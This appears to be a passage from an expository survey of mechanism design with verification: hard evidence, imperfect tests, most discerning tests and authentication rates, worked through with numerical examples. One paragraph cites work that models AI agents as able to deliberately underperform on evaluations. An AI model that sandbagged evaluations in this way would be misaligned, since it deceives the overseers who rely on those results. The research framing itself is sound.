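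A biased coin can also work. If the principal picks τ1 with probability p, lying is worth 10p to θ3 and 10(1 − p) to θ2. Both types are deterred if neither amount exceeds 6, the value of the low-quality good, so any p from 0.4 to 0.6 works. If the low-quality good were worth 4, no value of p would deter both types. In general, randomizing in this way can deter both types only if the low-quality good is worth at least half as much as the high-quality one.

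The agent must commit to his report before he learns which test he will face. Type θ2 would claim to be θ1 if he knew he would face τ2, and type θ3 would make the same claim if he knew he would face τ1. Ball and Kattwinkel also show that if the principal assigns one fixed test to each report, she can't achieve this allocation even when agents randomize their reports.

### Evidence that proves everything

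Models of hard evidence describe what the agent can show rather than what he can claim. An agent of type θ has a set E(θ) of documents or other items, and he can present or withhold any of them. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can show or hide the coin if he has it, but he has nothing to show if he doesn't.

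Bull and Watson looked for conditions under which the principal can settle in advance what evidence should accompany each report. They call evidence normal if every type θ has an item e(θ) with the following property:

if another type θ' also has e(θ), then θ' has everything in E(θ).

An item e(θ) is maximal evidence for an agent of type θ if it proves as much about him as all of his items together. The principal can safely ask for it from everyone who claims to be θ. A liar who can produce e(θ) also has every other item that θ has, so asking for a different item wouldn't exclude him and might let in other liars. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) summarises the result that, when evidence is normal, the principal loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which agents tell the truth and present maximal evidence.

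If an agent can hand over all his documents at once, the evidence is normal, because the complete file counts as one item. Bull and Watson therefore expect normality to be common in practice. It can fail when the agent can show only some of his documents. For example, suppose a grant for students who work attracts some applicants with only a student card, some with only a payslip, and some with both. If the application form accepts only one document, applicants who have both cannot prove it.

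*Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) studies evidence with this structure. In its example, the best outcome is worth 4 to everyone, the ordinary one 3, and the worst 0. The principal wants to reserve the best outcome for the type with both documents. She tosses a fair coin to decide which document anyone claiming to be that type must present, and gives him the worst outcome if he can't produce it. An applicant with only one document would get 2 on average by lying, but gets 3 by telling the truth. The coin toss makes up for the fact that applicants can't present both documents together. It does the same in Ball and Kattwinkel's example, where θ1 is the only type who can pass both τ1 and τ2.

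Green and Laffont's nested range condition is stronger than normality because it requires each type's own name to be his maximal evidence. Suppose that seniors in the parking example could also pass as intermediates. Intermediates and seniors could then make the same two reports, and "senior" would be maximal evidence for both, while "junior" would be maximal evidence for juniors. The evidence would therefore be normal, but the nested range condition would fail, because juniors can pass as intermediates and intermediates can pass as seniors, but juniors can't pass as seniors. The principal would only need to stop asking intermediates to prove that they are intermediates.

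### Did the revelation principle really fail?

Strausz argues that the revelation principle only appeared to fail because economists had defined the outcome too narrowly. He includes the evidence an agent must present as part of the outcome. An employee who claims to be an intermediate gets "a parking space, on condition that he passes as a senior". Anyone can make this claim freely, but a junior who makes it can't meet the condition, which Strausz models as a very large loss. Since every type can then send every message, the usual proof of the revelation principle works.

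Separating the claim from the proof also fixes a problem with Green and Laffont's messages. Suppose the firm has two car parks, which employees like equally, and wants to put intermediates in one and seniors in the other. Both groups have to report "senior" to distinguish themselves from juniors, so the firm can't tell from that report which group someone belongs to. The firm needs to let them add a message that requires no proof.

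Sometimes agents have too many messages available for the principal to get the outcome she wants. Suppose two types want different things, and she wants to give each the thing he likes less. If both can send the same message, one type will prefer whatever outcome she assigns to it, and will send that message to get it. She can solve this problem only if she can stop them from using that message.

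Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz therefore distinguish controllable evidence, where the contract can oblige the agent to present a particular item, from evidence where it can't. With controllable evidence, the ministry from earlier, which wants to post officials away from home, can offer the southern post on condition that the official presents a northern birth certificate, and the northern post on condition that he presents a southern one. Each official can meet only the condition attached to the post he doesn't want. If he is free to present nothing, the scheme fails because the ministry still has to send him somewhere.

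Control over which item the agent presents makes no difference if all types agree on the worst decision, because the principal can use that decision to punish him for presenting an unwanted item, as she could for skipping a test. It also makes no difference if every item is maximal evidence for some type. If the agent presents an unwanted item, the principal can treat him as the type for whom it is maximal. He gains nothing from this, because he could have imitated that type anyway.

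Bull and Watson prefer to keep the evidence separate from the outcome. They regard the archaeologist's decision to show his coin as inalienable, so the mechanism can't make it for him. Ball and Kattwinkel likewise let every agent fail every test. All these authors let an agent state his type without the statement itself having to prove it, so they don't really disagree about whether people can be induced to tell the truth. The practical question is whether a court would enforce a contract that obliges someone to present a document.

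### When catching big lies doesn't help

Caragiannis and colleagues show that a principal who insists on truthful reports and gives each report its own test can fail to benefit from catching large lies if small ones go undetected.

In one model, a type is a list of the agent's values for the possible outcomes, and the set of types is convex, so any type on the straight line between two possible types is also possible. The agent can report only types within a distance ε of his own. However small ε is, a principal who can use payments can truthfully implement exactly the same social choice functions as when agents can report anything. Caragiannis and colleagues credit this result to Aaron Archer and Robert Kleinberg.

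The reason is that ruling out small lies also rules out large ones. Consider buyers of a single item with values a < b < c. Neighbours can pass as each other, but c can't pass as a. A buyer who reports θ gets the item with probability q(θ) and pays t(θ). If c doesn't gain by claiming to be b, and b doesn't gain by claiming to be a, then

cq(c) − t(c) ≥ cq(b) − t(b)

bq(b) − t(b) ≥ bq(a) − t(a).

Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

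cq(c) − t(c) ≥ cq(a) − t(a) + (c − b)(q(b) − q(a)).

The last term can't be negative, because q(b) must be at least q(a) if neither a nor b gains by claiming to be the other. So c would not want to claim to be a even if he could do so undetected. Repeating the argument extends this to a lie of any size, and the same reasoning works along the line between any two types in a convex set.

This depends heavily on requiring buyers to report truthfully and then pass as themselves. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, whose value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, can misstate it by at most 0.1. If the seller requires truthful reports, she can do no better than her fixed price of 1/2, which earns 0.25 on average. If she instead charges 0.1 more than whatever value he reports, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 reports 0.7, the lowest value he can, and pays 0.8. She collects the full value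 from every buyer above 0.1 and earns 0.495 on average. She could get the same result with truthful reports by changing the test so that a buyer who reports 0.8 has to pass as 0.7, which no one with a value above 0.8 can do.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove a similar result about voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules with at least three candidates, each of whom can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting his ranking under such a rule, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this remains true even if a voter can lie only by swapping two adjacent candidates in his ranking.

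To see why, suppose one such swap changes the winner from A to B. The voter must have ranked A above B before the swap, or he would have gained by making it. His new ranking must put B above A, or a voter who really held that ranking would gain by swapping back. So he must have swapped A and B.

Any larger lie can't help the voter either. He can get from his true ranking to the false one through a series of adjacent swaps without swapping the same pair twice. Whenever the winner changes, the old and new winners trade places for the only time in the series, so his true ranking must have the old winner above the new one. Each change of winner therefore gives him someone he likes less. These results led Caragiannis and colleagues to develop a model in which the principal catches lies with some probability and can fine the liar.

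### When people can lie in only one direction

Verification is much more useful when people can lie in only one direction. The argument about buyers depends on a and b each being able to claim to be the other. If types form a finite list and agents can lie only downward, the principal can implement any social choice function truthfully by paying enough extra for higher reports. Caragiannis and colleagues note that one-sided verification has produced strong results for job scheduling, where a machine's owner may be able to understate its speed but not overstate it.

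In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that can underperform on an evaluation but can't fake an ability they lack. An agent that can imitate a weaker one can also imitate any agent the weaker one can, so the nested range condition is satisfied and the revelation principle still holds. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends their model to agents whose abilities and permissions change over time.

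In some auctions, one-sided verification can replace payments. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo, 2019) discusses an earlier model in which a government allocates licences to sell goods in different cities. The government can check that a company has enough stock to justify its bid, so companies can't overbid. If each company wants only one particular bundle of licences, this check is enough to implement any allocation rule that would work with payments, because a winning company already gets the bundle it wants and a losing company could win only by overbidding.

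The check is no longer enough if a company would accept either of two bundles. Suppose a company values a licence for Paris at 10 and one for Lyon at 8, and wants only one of them. A rival values Paris at 9 and has no use for Lyon. To create the most value, the government should give Lyon to the company and Paris to the rival, for a total of 17. But the company can claim that Lyon is worth nothing to it. Giving it Paris then appears to create 10, compared with 9 from giving Paris to the rival. The company therefore gets the licence it prefers without overbidding.

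## Which test screens best for a given report

When tests never err, the principal can compare two of them by listing who passes each. Tests that err are harder to compare because one may be easier for honest agents while the other is harder for liars, and some liars may do well on one and badly on the other.

Ball and Kattwinkel rank tests separately for each report, because a test that checks one claim well may be useless for checking another. They call one test more θ-discerning than another if the principal could use it in place of the other for people who report type θ, whatever she is trying to achieve.

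### Converting one result into another

Suppose the principal gives test ψ to anyone who reports θ, and is considering switching to test τ. She can keep her existing rules for what happens after a pass or a fail on ψ if she converts each result on τ into a result on ψ. She records a pass on ψ with probability k1 if the agent passes τ, and with probability k0 if he fails it.

Test τ is more θ-discerning than ψ if she can find probabilities k1 and k0, with k1 ≥ k0, such that

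π(τ|θ)k1 + (1 − π(τ|θ))k0 = π(ψ|θ)

and, for every other type θ',

π(τ|θ')k1 + (1 − π(τ|θ'))k0 ≤ π(ψ|θ').

The equation means that type θ is as likely to pass after the conversion as before, and the inequality means that no other type becomes more likely to pass. Because the inequality allows equality, every test is more θ-discerning than itself.

In the following case, the principal sets k1 = 0.75 and k0 = 0, so she counts three passes in four and no fails.

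| Type | Passes τ | Passes ψ | Passes τ after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ' | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| θ'' | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

Type θ passes as often as he did on ψ and the other two types pass less often, so τ is more θ-discerning than ψ. ψ is not more θ-discerning than τ, because to raise θ's pass rate on ψ from 0.6 to 0.8, the principal would have to count at least half of all fails as passes. Type θ' would then pass with probability at least 0.65, compared with 0.2 on τ.

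When an employer is filling a job that everyone wants, the better test reduces how often she must hire people she doesn't want. Suppose she rejects anyone who fails. With ψ, type θ' can get the job with probability 0.3 by claiming to be θ, so she has to hire him at least that often to keep him honest. With τ and the conversion, she only has to hire him with probability 0.15. She could also count every pass on τ and hire θ with probability 0.8. The two lies would then succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, still less often than under ψ.

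The condition k1 ≥ k0 is needed because agents can fail on purpose. If k1 were smaller than k0, an agent would be more likely to get a recorded pass by failing τ than by passing it. An agent of any type who wanted a recorded pass would then fail τ deliberately and get one with probability k0.

### Comparing pass rates and failure rates

The principal can often avoid searching for k1 and k0. If θ is at least as likely to pass τ as ψ, she can compare how often other types pass relative to θ. Test τ is more θ-discerning if, for every other type θ',

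π(τ|θ')/π(τ|θ) ≤ π(ψ|θ')/π(ψ|θ).

In the table, θ' passes τ a quarter as often as θ does, and ψ half as often. θ'' passes τ half as often as θ does, and ψ three-quarters as often. To convert τ's results, the principal then only has to ignore just enough passes to bring θ's pass rate down to his rate on ψ.

If type θ is less likely to pass test τ than test ψ, the principal has to raise his pass rate on τ by counting some failures as passes. This also helps other types who claim to be θ, especially those who fail often. Test τ is then more θ-discerning than ψ if, for every other type, the ratio of that type's failure rate to θ's is at least as high on τ as on ψ.

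Suppose θ passes an exam with probability 0.5 and an interview with probability 0.6, while the only possible liar passes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The liar fails the exam 1.8 times as often as θ, and the interview 1.5 times as often. The exam is therefore more θ-discerning, even though θ is less likely to pass it. If the principal accepts everyone who passes the exam and a random fifth of those who fail, θ is accepted with probability 0.6, the same as in the interview, but the liar is accepted with probability 0.28 instead of 0.4.

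A harder test must be much better at distinguishing θ from the liar before it can replace an easier one. Suppose θ passes the exam with probability 0.5 and the liar with probability 0.1, and lowering the pass mark raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4. The strict mark can't replace the lenient one, even though θ is five times as likely as the liar to pass under the strict mark and only twice as likely under the lenient one. To get θ through with probability 0.8 under the strict mark, the principal would have to forgive 60% of failures, and the liar would then get through with probability 0.64 instead of 0.4.

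The lenient mark can't replace the strict one either. To lower θ's chance to 0.5, she would count only five of every eight passes, but the liar's chance would then be 0.25, compared with 0.1 under the strict mark. So neither mark is more θ-discerning than the other. She would prefer the strict mark if she mainly wanted to keep the liar out, and the lenient one if she mainly wanted to let θ in.

In a 2019 draft, Ball and Kattwinkel wrongly say that a hard test that θ passes with probability 0.375 can replace an easier one that he passes with probability 0.75. They reason that he does better relative to other types on the hard test. But under their own definition, the principal would have to forgive 60% of failures on the hard test to keep θ's chance of passing at 0.75. The types least like θ would then pass with probability 0.625, compared with 0.5 on the easier test. The published version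 leaves the example out.

The principal can choose a test most easily when the test that θ is most likely to pass is also the one that every other type is least likely to pass. In the earlier hiring example, test a meets this condition for type A and test b meets it for type B, if ties are allowed, since type C passes both tests equally often.

These shortcuts can miss some cases in which one test is better, particularly when some liars are stronger than θ and others are weaker. Suppose θ passes both tests half the time, and the other two types have these pass rates:

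| Type | Passes τ | Passes ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than θ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stronger than θ | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The principal can reproduce the pass rates of ψ from τ by counting a pass on τ as a pass with probability 3/4 and a fail as a pass with probability 1/4. The weaker type then passes with probability 0.3 and the stronger with probability 0.7, as they did on ψ. If she took the result of τ at face value, the weaker type would pass less often than on ψ and the stronger more often. If she ignored the result and tossed a fair coin, both would pass half the time, which is too often for the weaker type. So τ is more θ-discerning than ψ, although we could not tell this by comparing pass rates or failure rates alone.

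In a 2023 draft, Ball and Kattwinkel give a condition that covers every such case. Every fair conversion is a mixture of two extremes. One makes the converted result depend on τ as strongly as possible, similar to how colleges match percentiles to convert SAT scores into ACT scores. The other ignores τ. A principal would want the first extreme against weaker liars and the second against stronger ones. Test τ is more θ-discerning if a single mixture works against all of these liars.

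### Replacing a test

By Ball and Kattwinkel's replacement theorem, if test τ is more θ-discerning than test ψ, the principal can replace ψ with τ for type θ and still implement the same social choice function.

To prove it, let x1 and x0 be the decisions, possibly lotteries, that follow a pass and a fail on ψ after the report θ. The principal now gives τ to anyone who reports θ, converts the result into a pass or fail on ψ, and chooses x1 or x0 accordingly. She keeps her rules for all other reports. An honest θ who tries still gets x1 with probability π(ψ|θ), because the conversion preserves his probability of passing.

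Now consider a liar of type θ' who reports θ. Let c be his chance of a converted pass if he tries:

c = π(τ|θ')k1 + (1 − π(τ|θ'))k0.

If the liar tries with probability a, he gets x1 with probability ac + (1 − a)k0. Since k1 ≥ k0, c is at least k0, so this probability is at most c, which is at most π(ψ|θ'). Under the old rules, he could have obtained x1 with any probability from zero to π(ψ|θ') by choosing how often to try on ψ. He could therefore already get anything that lying gets him now, and he preferred to tell the truth. The same reasoning shows that θ gains nothing by failing on purpose.

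The proof makes no assumption about the agent's preferences. Some types may prefer x1 and others x0, with or without payments. If the principal doesn't care which test she gives, her payoff doesn't change, because every type gets the same decision as before.

The argument also works if the principal originally chose at random among several tests after the report θ, provided τ is more θ-discerning than each of them. She can privately draw one of those tests, give τ instead, and convert the result into a result on the test she drew. She then no longer needs to randomise over which test she gives.

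### One test for each type

A test is most θ-discerning if it is more θ-discerning than every other available test. If each type θ has such a test, the principal can give only that test to everyone who reports θ. Ball and Kattwinkel's main theorem is that this assignment lets her implement every social choice function she could implement in any other way, whatever the possible decisions and the agent's preferences over them, so she can choose the tests before she knows what she wants to achieve.

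Conversely, if one fixed assignment of tests is good enough for every set of decisions and preferences, it must give each type a most discerning test. To prove this, Ball and Kattwinkel take an assignment that gives τ to type θ, pick any other test ψ, and construct a problem that the principal can solve with τ only if τ is more θ-discerning than ψ.

The problem has three possible decisions. Every type values the best one at 1 and the worst at 0, and each type θ' values the middle one at π(ψ|θ'). The principal gives the middle decision to anyone who doesn't report θ. Anyone who reports θ takes ψ, and gets the best decision if he passes and the worst if he fails. Reporting θ is therefore worth π(ψ|θ') to type θ', the same as the middle decision. Types other than θ would do just as well by claiming to be θ, but no type can gain by lying.

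Suppose she has to use τ for reports of θ. Let k1 and k0 be the probabilities that she chooses the best decision after a pass and a fail on τ. The fairness equation must hold for θ to get the same lottery as before. She also needs k1 ≥ k0, or θ would fail on purpose. The other types were already indifferent, so they would lie if claiming to be θ got them any more than before. The inequality must therefore hold for each of them. These are the conditions for τ to be more θ-discerning than ψ.

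In the first numerical example, a worse test leads θ' to lie. Suppose the problem is designed for τ, so that the middle decision is worth 0.2 to θ', but the principal has to use ψ instead of τ. Type θ must get the best decision with probability 0.8, so θ' can get at least 0.65 by claiming to be θ.

When tests never err, a most θ-discerning test is the hardest one that θ can pass, meaning anyone who can pass it can also pass every other test that θ can pass. Bull and Watson's maximal evidence is the special case in which each test is a request for a particular document.

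At the other extreme, a test can't help verify a claim to be θ if every other type is at least as likely to pass it as θ is. Every available test is at least as good as one of these, since the principal can ignore the result and record a pass with the right probability. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that two tests are equally good for θ only if both are useless in this way or each type is equally likely to pass either one.

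The 2019 draft extends the theorem to several agents who each see only their own test. If every agent has a most discerning test for each of his types, the principal can choose each agent's test based only on that agent's report. Her decision can still depend on all agents' reports and test results.

### Why statistical information is the wrong measure

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if someone who saw only the result of the first could reproduce the second by adding noise. For pass-fail tests, this means that some k1 and k0 turn results on τ into results on ψ with exactly the right probabilities for every type. Ball and Kattwinkel require the probabilities to match exactly only for θ, with inequalities for the other types, but they also require k1 ≥ k0.

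Neither ranking implies the other. In the first table, τ is more θ-discerning than ψ but not more informative in Blackwell's sense. The only conversion that reproduces the pass rates of both θ and θ' on ψ is k1 = 0.7 and k0 = 0.2, which gives θ'' a pass rate of 0.4 instead of its actual 0.45. This difference doesn't matter to a principal who only wants to stop other types from claiming to be θ.

Deb and Stewart's tasks q and r show how a more informative test can be worse. To reproduce r from q, the employer has to record a success with probability 0.1 after a success on q and 0.6 after a failure. The first suitable type succeeds at q half the time, so this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, which matches that type's success rate on r. The rates for the other two types also match. But failing q makes a recorded success more likely, so workers who want to be promoted would fail on purpose.

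The employer did well to let workers choose because each suitable type chose the task that was better for verifying his own claim. Task q is better for checking the first suitable type. If the employer counts only 70% of successes at q, this type does as well at q as at r, while the other two types do worse at q than at r. Task r is better for checking the second suitable type, because the other two types are both better at q than he is.

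Blackwell's ranking doesn't change if someone swaps the labels "pass" and "fail", which is a problem when people can fail on purpose. In the disability example, suppose that the strength test and the X-ray never err, and that an injured person passes the X-ray by showing a fracture. If everyone tried to pass, either test would reveal who was injured and their results would differ only in their labels, so Blackwell's ranking treats them as equally informative. But a healthy person can fail the strength test on purpose, so it is useless for checking a claim to be injured, though perfect for checking a claim to be healthy, and the X-ray is the opposite.

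Blackwell's ranking is the right one if agents can't deliberately fail without the principal knowing. Ball and Kattwinkel note that both of their theorems then hold with his order in place of theirs, whether agents have no control over the result or can only skip the test openly. The principal can safely reward failure, so she no longer needs k1 ≥ k0, but she must match each type's chance of passing exactly. A liar who prefers the decision after a fail previously had no way to lower his chance of passing. If the new test lowered it, he could gain from lying in a way he couldn't before.

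Deb and Stewart show that an employer can also choose tasks by their statistical informativeness when agents can fail on purpose undetected, if every type suitable for promotion is at least as likely as every unsuitable type to succeed at each task. They call this condition group monotonicity. When it holds and one task is more informative than the rest, it is optimal to set that task every time, even over a long series of tasks, and promote workers who succeed more than a certain number of times. Workers then have no reason to fail on purpose. Simulating a less informative task with the results of the better one never requires the employer to reward failure, because that would make unsuitable workers more successful than suitable ones.

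Group monotonicity fails if some unsuitable type is better at a task than some suitable type. Deb and Stewart show that there is then always a less informative task, and a mix of workers, for which the employer should not set the more informative one every time. A firm whose good workers are all-rounders can therefore choose its tests by how informative they are, but a firm that needs specialists has to consider how workers will respond.

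The theory of hypothesis testing offers a closer match. The null hypothesis is "this agent is θ", and a fail is a rejection. In the first table, ψ and the converted version of τ both wrongly reject an honest θ with probability 0.4. But the converted test rejects θ' with probability 0.85 instead of 0.7, and θ'' with probability 0.7 instead of 0.55. Statisticians call a test uniformly more powerful if, for the same rate of wrongful rejection, it is at least as good at detecting every alternative. A most θ-discerning test corresponds to a uniformly most powerful one, with the added condition k1 ≥ k0. Statisticians don't need that condition because nobody is choosing the data to suit himself.

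### When no single test is best

A type may have no most discerning test, just as uniformly most powerful tests often don't exist. In the parking example, the senior test keeps juniors from passing as intermediates but lets seniors through, while the intermediate test screens out seniors but lets juniors through. Neither test is more discerning than the other for intermediates, so the firm has to keep both. It can drop the junior test for intermediates, since they can't pass it. It needs only the junior test for juniors and only the senior test for seniors.

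The same procedure works for tests that err. For each type, the principal can discard any test if she keeps another that is more discerning for that type. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that she loses nothing by choosing only among the remaining tests, although she may have to choose at random, as in the earlier example of a coin toss between two tests that deterred two liars. With infinitely many tests, the result needs some technical conditions. It is easy to check whether one test is more discerning than another for a given type, because this only requires finding two numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

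How much this helps depends on how many tests the principal can discard. If two or more remain for some type, the best one depends on which lies she needs to deter, so she can't choose between them until she knows her goal.

The lack of a most discerning test doesn't always matter. In the hiring example, type C has no such test, because test a is better at stopping B from claiming to be C, and test b is better at stopping A. But nobody has a reason to claim to be C, since A and B are much more likely to get the job if they are honest. The employer can therefore ignore test results and give anyone who reports C the promised 0.3 probability of being hired.

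### Tests with more than two scores

Many tests produce a grade or a mark instead of a pass or a fail. Ball and Kattwinkel extend the definition to any finite set of scores, some of which rank above others. The agent can secretly lower his score to any that ranks below it. A conversion now turns each score on τ into a lottery over scores on ψ, and it must meet three conditions:

- A higher score on τ never leads to a worse lottery. This takes the place of k1 ≥ k0.
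- An honest θ ends up with exactly the same distribution of scores as he would have had on ψ.
- No other type ends up with a better distribution than he would have had on ψ.

One distribution is better than another here if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every standard. With grades, for example, the chance of an A must be at least as high, and so must the chance of a B or better.

Using the full range of scores can restore a single best test. Suppose the exam with two possible pass marks actually produces three grades:

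| Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Liar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The strict pass mark passes only those with an A, and the lenient one also passes those with a B. Neither can replace the other, but a principal who sees the grade can work out both results. The graded exam is therefore more θ-discerning than either pass-fail version. It also lets her make a different decision for each grade, such as a full-time job for an A, a part-time job for a B, and no job for a C.

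The ranking of scores can be incomplete. Suppose the firm in the parking example can give both the intermediate test and the senior test to anyone who reports "intermediate". Intermediates pass both, juniors pass only the first, and seniors pass only the second. An intermediate can throw away either pass, but a junior can't exchange his pass on the first test for a pass on the second, so neither passing only the first test nor passing only the second ranks above the other. The combined test excludes both juniors and seniors, so the firm no longer has to choose which group to keep out.

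The revelation principle and the replacement theorem still hold when tests can give several scores, and a most discerning assignment of tests is still enough for every goal. Ball and Kattwinkel do not extend the converse to this case, so it remains open whether an assignment that is enough for every goal must be most discerning.

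## Reducing the problem to one table of pass probabilities

If every type has a most discerning test, the principal can decide which test to assign to each report before considering anything else. The only information she then needs about the tests is a single table of how likely each type is to pass each test.

Suppose a theatre offers different discounts to students, veterans and pensioners. Each customer belongs to exactly one group and has one card to prove it. The theatre asks customers for the card for the group they claim, but its checker accepts a wrong card one time in ten.

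| True type | Passes as a student | Passes as a veteran | Passes as a pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Veteran | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pensioner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Let t̂(θ') be the most discerning test for θ'. The authentication rate is

α(θ'|θ) = π(t̂(θ')|θ),

which is the chance that type θ passes the test that the principal gives to anyone who reports θ'. In the table, the row is the true type θ and the column is the reported type θ'. If a type has several most discerning tests, it doesn't matter which one the principal picks.

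### Two decisions for each report

The principal now chooses only two decisions for each report θ': g1(θ') if the agent passes and g0(θ') if he fails. Either may be a lottery. If type θ reports θ' and tries, he can expect

Try(θ'|θ) = u(g0(θ'), θ) + α(θ'|θ) [u(g1(θ'), θ) − u(g0(θ'), θ)].

In Ball and Kattwinkel's reduced problem, the principal maximizes the average over types of

v(g0(θ), θ) + α(θ|θ) [v(g1(θ), θ) − v(g0(θ), θ)]

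subject to

Try(θ|θ) ≥ max{Try(θ'|θ), u(g0(θ'), θ)} for every θ and θ'.

This is the earlier incentive constraint with a single test for each report.

The reduced problem is much smaller. With ten types and fifty tests, the original protocol has 500 probabilities, one for giving each test after each report, and 1,000 decisions. The reduced problem has 20 decisions.

It becomes simpler still if honest agents always pass. The decision after a fail then drops out of the principal's objective and serves only as a threat. Suppose also that some decision is worth zero to every type and no decision is worse. The principal can use it after every fail, and a social choice function f is within her reach exactly when

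u(f(θ), θ) ≥ α(θ'|θ) u(f(θ'), θ) for every θ and θ'.

This is the constraint for reports alone, except that the value of each lie is multiplied by the probability of passing the test. Suppose a theatre ticket is worth 50 to everyone, students pay 10, pensioners pay 30, and the theatre turns away anyone who fails. An honest pensioner keeps a surplus of 20. If he claimed to be a student, he would pass with probability 0.1, so his expected surplus would be 0.1 × 40 = 4.

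### A test is not a fixed cost of lying

In the older models, lying has a fixed cost. Kephart and Conitzer, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, write this cost as c(θ, θ') and suggest that it may reflect the effort an agent of type θ needs to make himself indistinguishable from an honest θ'.

In the reduced problem, the corresponding cost is the difference between being believed for certain and having to take the test:

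(1 − α(θ'|θ)) [u(g1(θ'), θ) − u(g0(θ'), θ)].

The test determines the first factor and the principal's decisions determine the second. For the pensioner who claims to be a student, the cost is 0.9 × 40 = 36. If the theatre let people who failed the test buy a ticket for 45, the pensioner would keep a surplus of 5 after failing, and the cost would fall to 0.9 × 35 = 31.5. If the theatre ignored the test result, the cost would be zero.

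The difference matters most when the stakes change. Suppose the theatre hosts a famous singer, and every value and price is ten times as high. An honest pensioner now keeps 200. With the test, lying is worth 0.1 × 400 = 40, so he still tells the truth. With a fixed lying cost of 36, lying would be worth 400 − 36 = 364, so he would lie.

### When a table can stand in for the tests

A modeller may want to start with a table of pass probabilities, without mentioning tests. To find out whether she can, she treats each column as a test and checks whether it is the most discerning test in the table for its type. If any column fails this check, adding more tests can't help, because that column would then have to be the most discerning in a larger set.

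Ball and Kattwinkel simplify this check for tables that meet a side condition:

α(θ|θ) ≥ α(θ'|θ) and α(θ|θ) ≥ α(θ|θ') for all θ and θ'.

In other words, each type is at least as likely to pass his own test as any other test, and no other type is more likely to pass it than he is. Under this condition, α is most discerning exactly when any three types θ1, θ2 and θ3 satisfy

α(θ2|θ1) α(θ3|θ2) ≤ α(θ2|θ2) α(θ3|θ1).

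The proof uses the comparison of pass rates from the previous section. Let τ2 and τ3 be the tests for θ2 and θ3. Since θ2 passes τ2 at least as often as τ3, τ2 can replace τ3 for checking a claim to be θ2 if every other type θ1 does no better, relative to θ2, on τ2 than on τ3:

α(θ2|θ1)/α(θ2|θ2) ≤ α(θ3|θ1)/α(θ3|θ2).

Multiplying out gives the product condition. Comparing pass rates can miss cases where τ2 is better, but only if some liars outperform θ2 on his own test, which the side condition rules out.

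Without the side condition, the product condition can give the wrong answer in either direction. Suppose θ2's test is the exam with the strict pass mark from the previous section, which θ2 passes with probability 0.5 and the liar with probability 0.1. θ3's test is the same exam with the lenient mark, which θ2 passes with probability 0.8 and the liar with probability 0.4. The product condition holds, since 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 is less than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but the strict mark can't replace the lenient one because θ2 passes θ3's test more often than his own.

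The product condition can also fail when one test can replace the other. In the earlier example with a weaker and a stronger liar, θ2 passes each test with probability 0.5, while the stronger liar passes θ2's test with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. θ2's test can replace the other, but the product condition fails because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 exceeds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The longer condition in Ball and Kattwinkel's 2023 draft covers tables like this one.

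### No shortcuts through a third type

If honest agents always pass, the side condition holds automatically and the product condition becomes

α(θ3|θ1) ≥ α(θ2|θ1) α(θ3|θ2).

The right side is the probability that two independent impersonations both succeed, θ1 posing as θ2 and θ2 posing as θ3. θ1 must be at least that likely to succeed when posing directly as θ3. For example, if a student can pass as a veteran half the time and a veteran can pass as a pensioner half the time, a student must be able to pass as a pensioner at least a quarter of the time.

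Taking logarithms turns this condition into the triangle inequality, with −ln α(θ'|θ) as the distance from θ to θ'. The distance is zero if θ can always pass as θ' and infinite if he never can. Under the inequality, the direct route from θ1 to θ3 is never longer than a detour through θ2.

The triangle inequality also matters when lying has a fixed cost. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, note that the revelation principle can fail in such models. Ball and Kattwinkel cite an earlier result by Kephart and Conitzer that the principle holds if the costs satisfy the triangle inequality.

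The reason is easiest to see with payments. Suppose θ2 would have posed as θ3 at a cost. The principal can instead let him report truthfully, give him what he would have received by reporting θ3, and charge him the cost he saved. If θ1 now claims to be θ2, he pays that charge and also bears the cost of posing as θ2. By the triangle inequality, the total is at least what it would have cost him to pose as θ3 under the old rules, so the change gives him no better option than he had before.

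### Which technologies qualify

Checking cards with a constant error rate ε, as the theatre does, always qualifies. An honest agent passes for certain and anyone else passes with probability ε, so two impersonations in a row succeed with probability ε², which is less than ε.

The error rates can differ. If they all lie between 4% and 20%, two impersonations in a row both succeed at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so going through an intermediate type is never more likely to succeed than impersonating the target directly. Over a wider range, the modeller has to check each combination of three types.

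In many applications, similar types are harder to tell apart. Ball and Kattwinkel capture this with

α(θ'|θ) = exp(−d(θ, θ')),

where d is any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The product condition follows at once. With types 0, 1 and 2 on a line, type 0 passes as 1 with probability e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and type 1 passes as 2 equally often. Type 0 passes as 2 with probability e⁻², or about 0.14, which is exactly the product.

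Squaring the distance gives a bell-shaped curve that breaks the condition. Type 0 still passes as type 1 with probability e⁻¹, and type 1 passes as type 2 with the same probability, so the product is still e⁻². But type 0 passes as type 2 with probability only e⁻⁴, or about 0.02.

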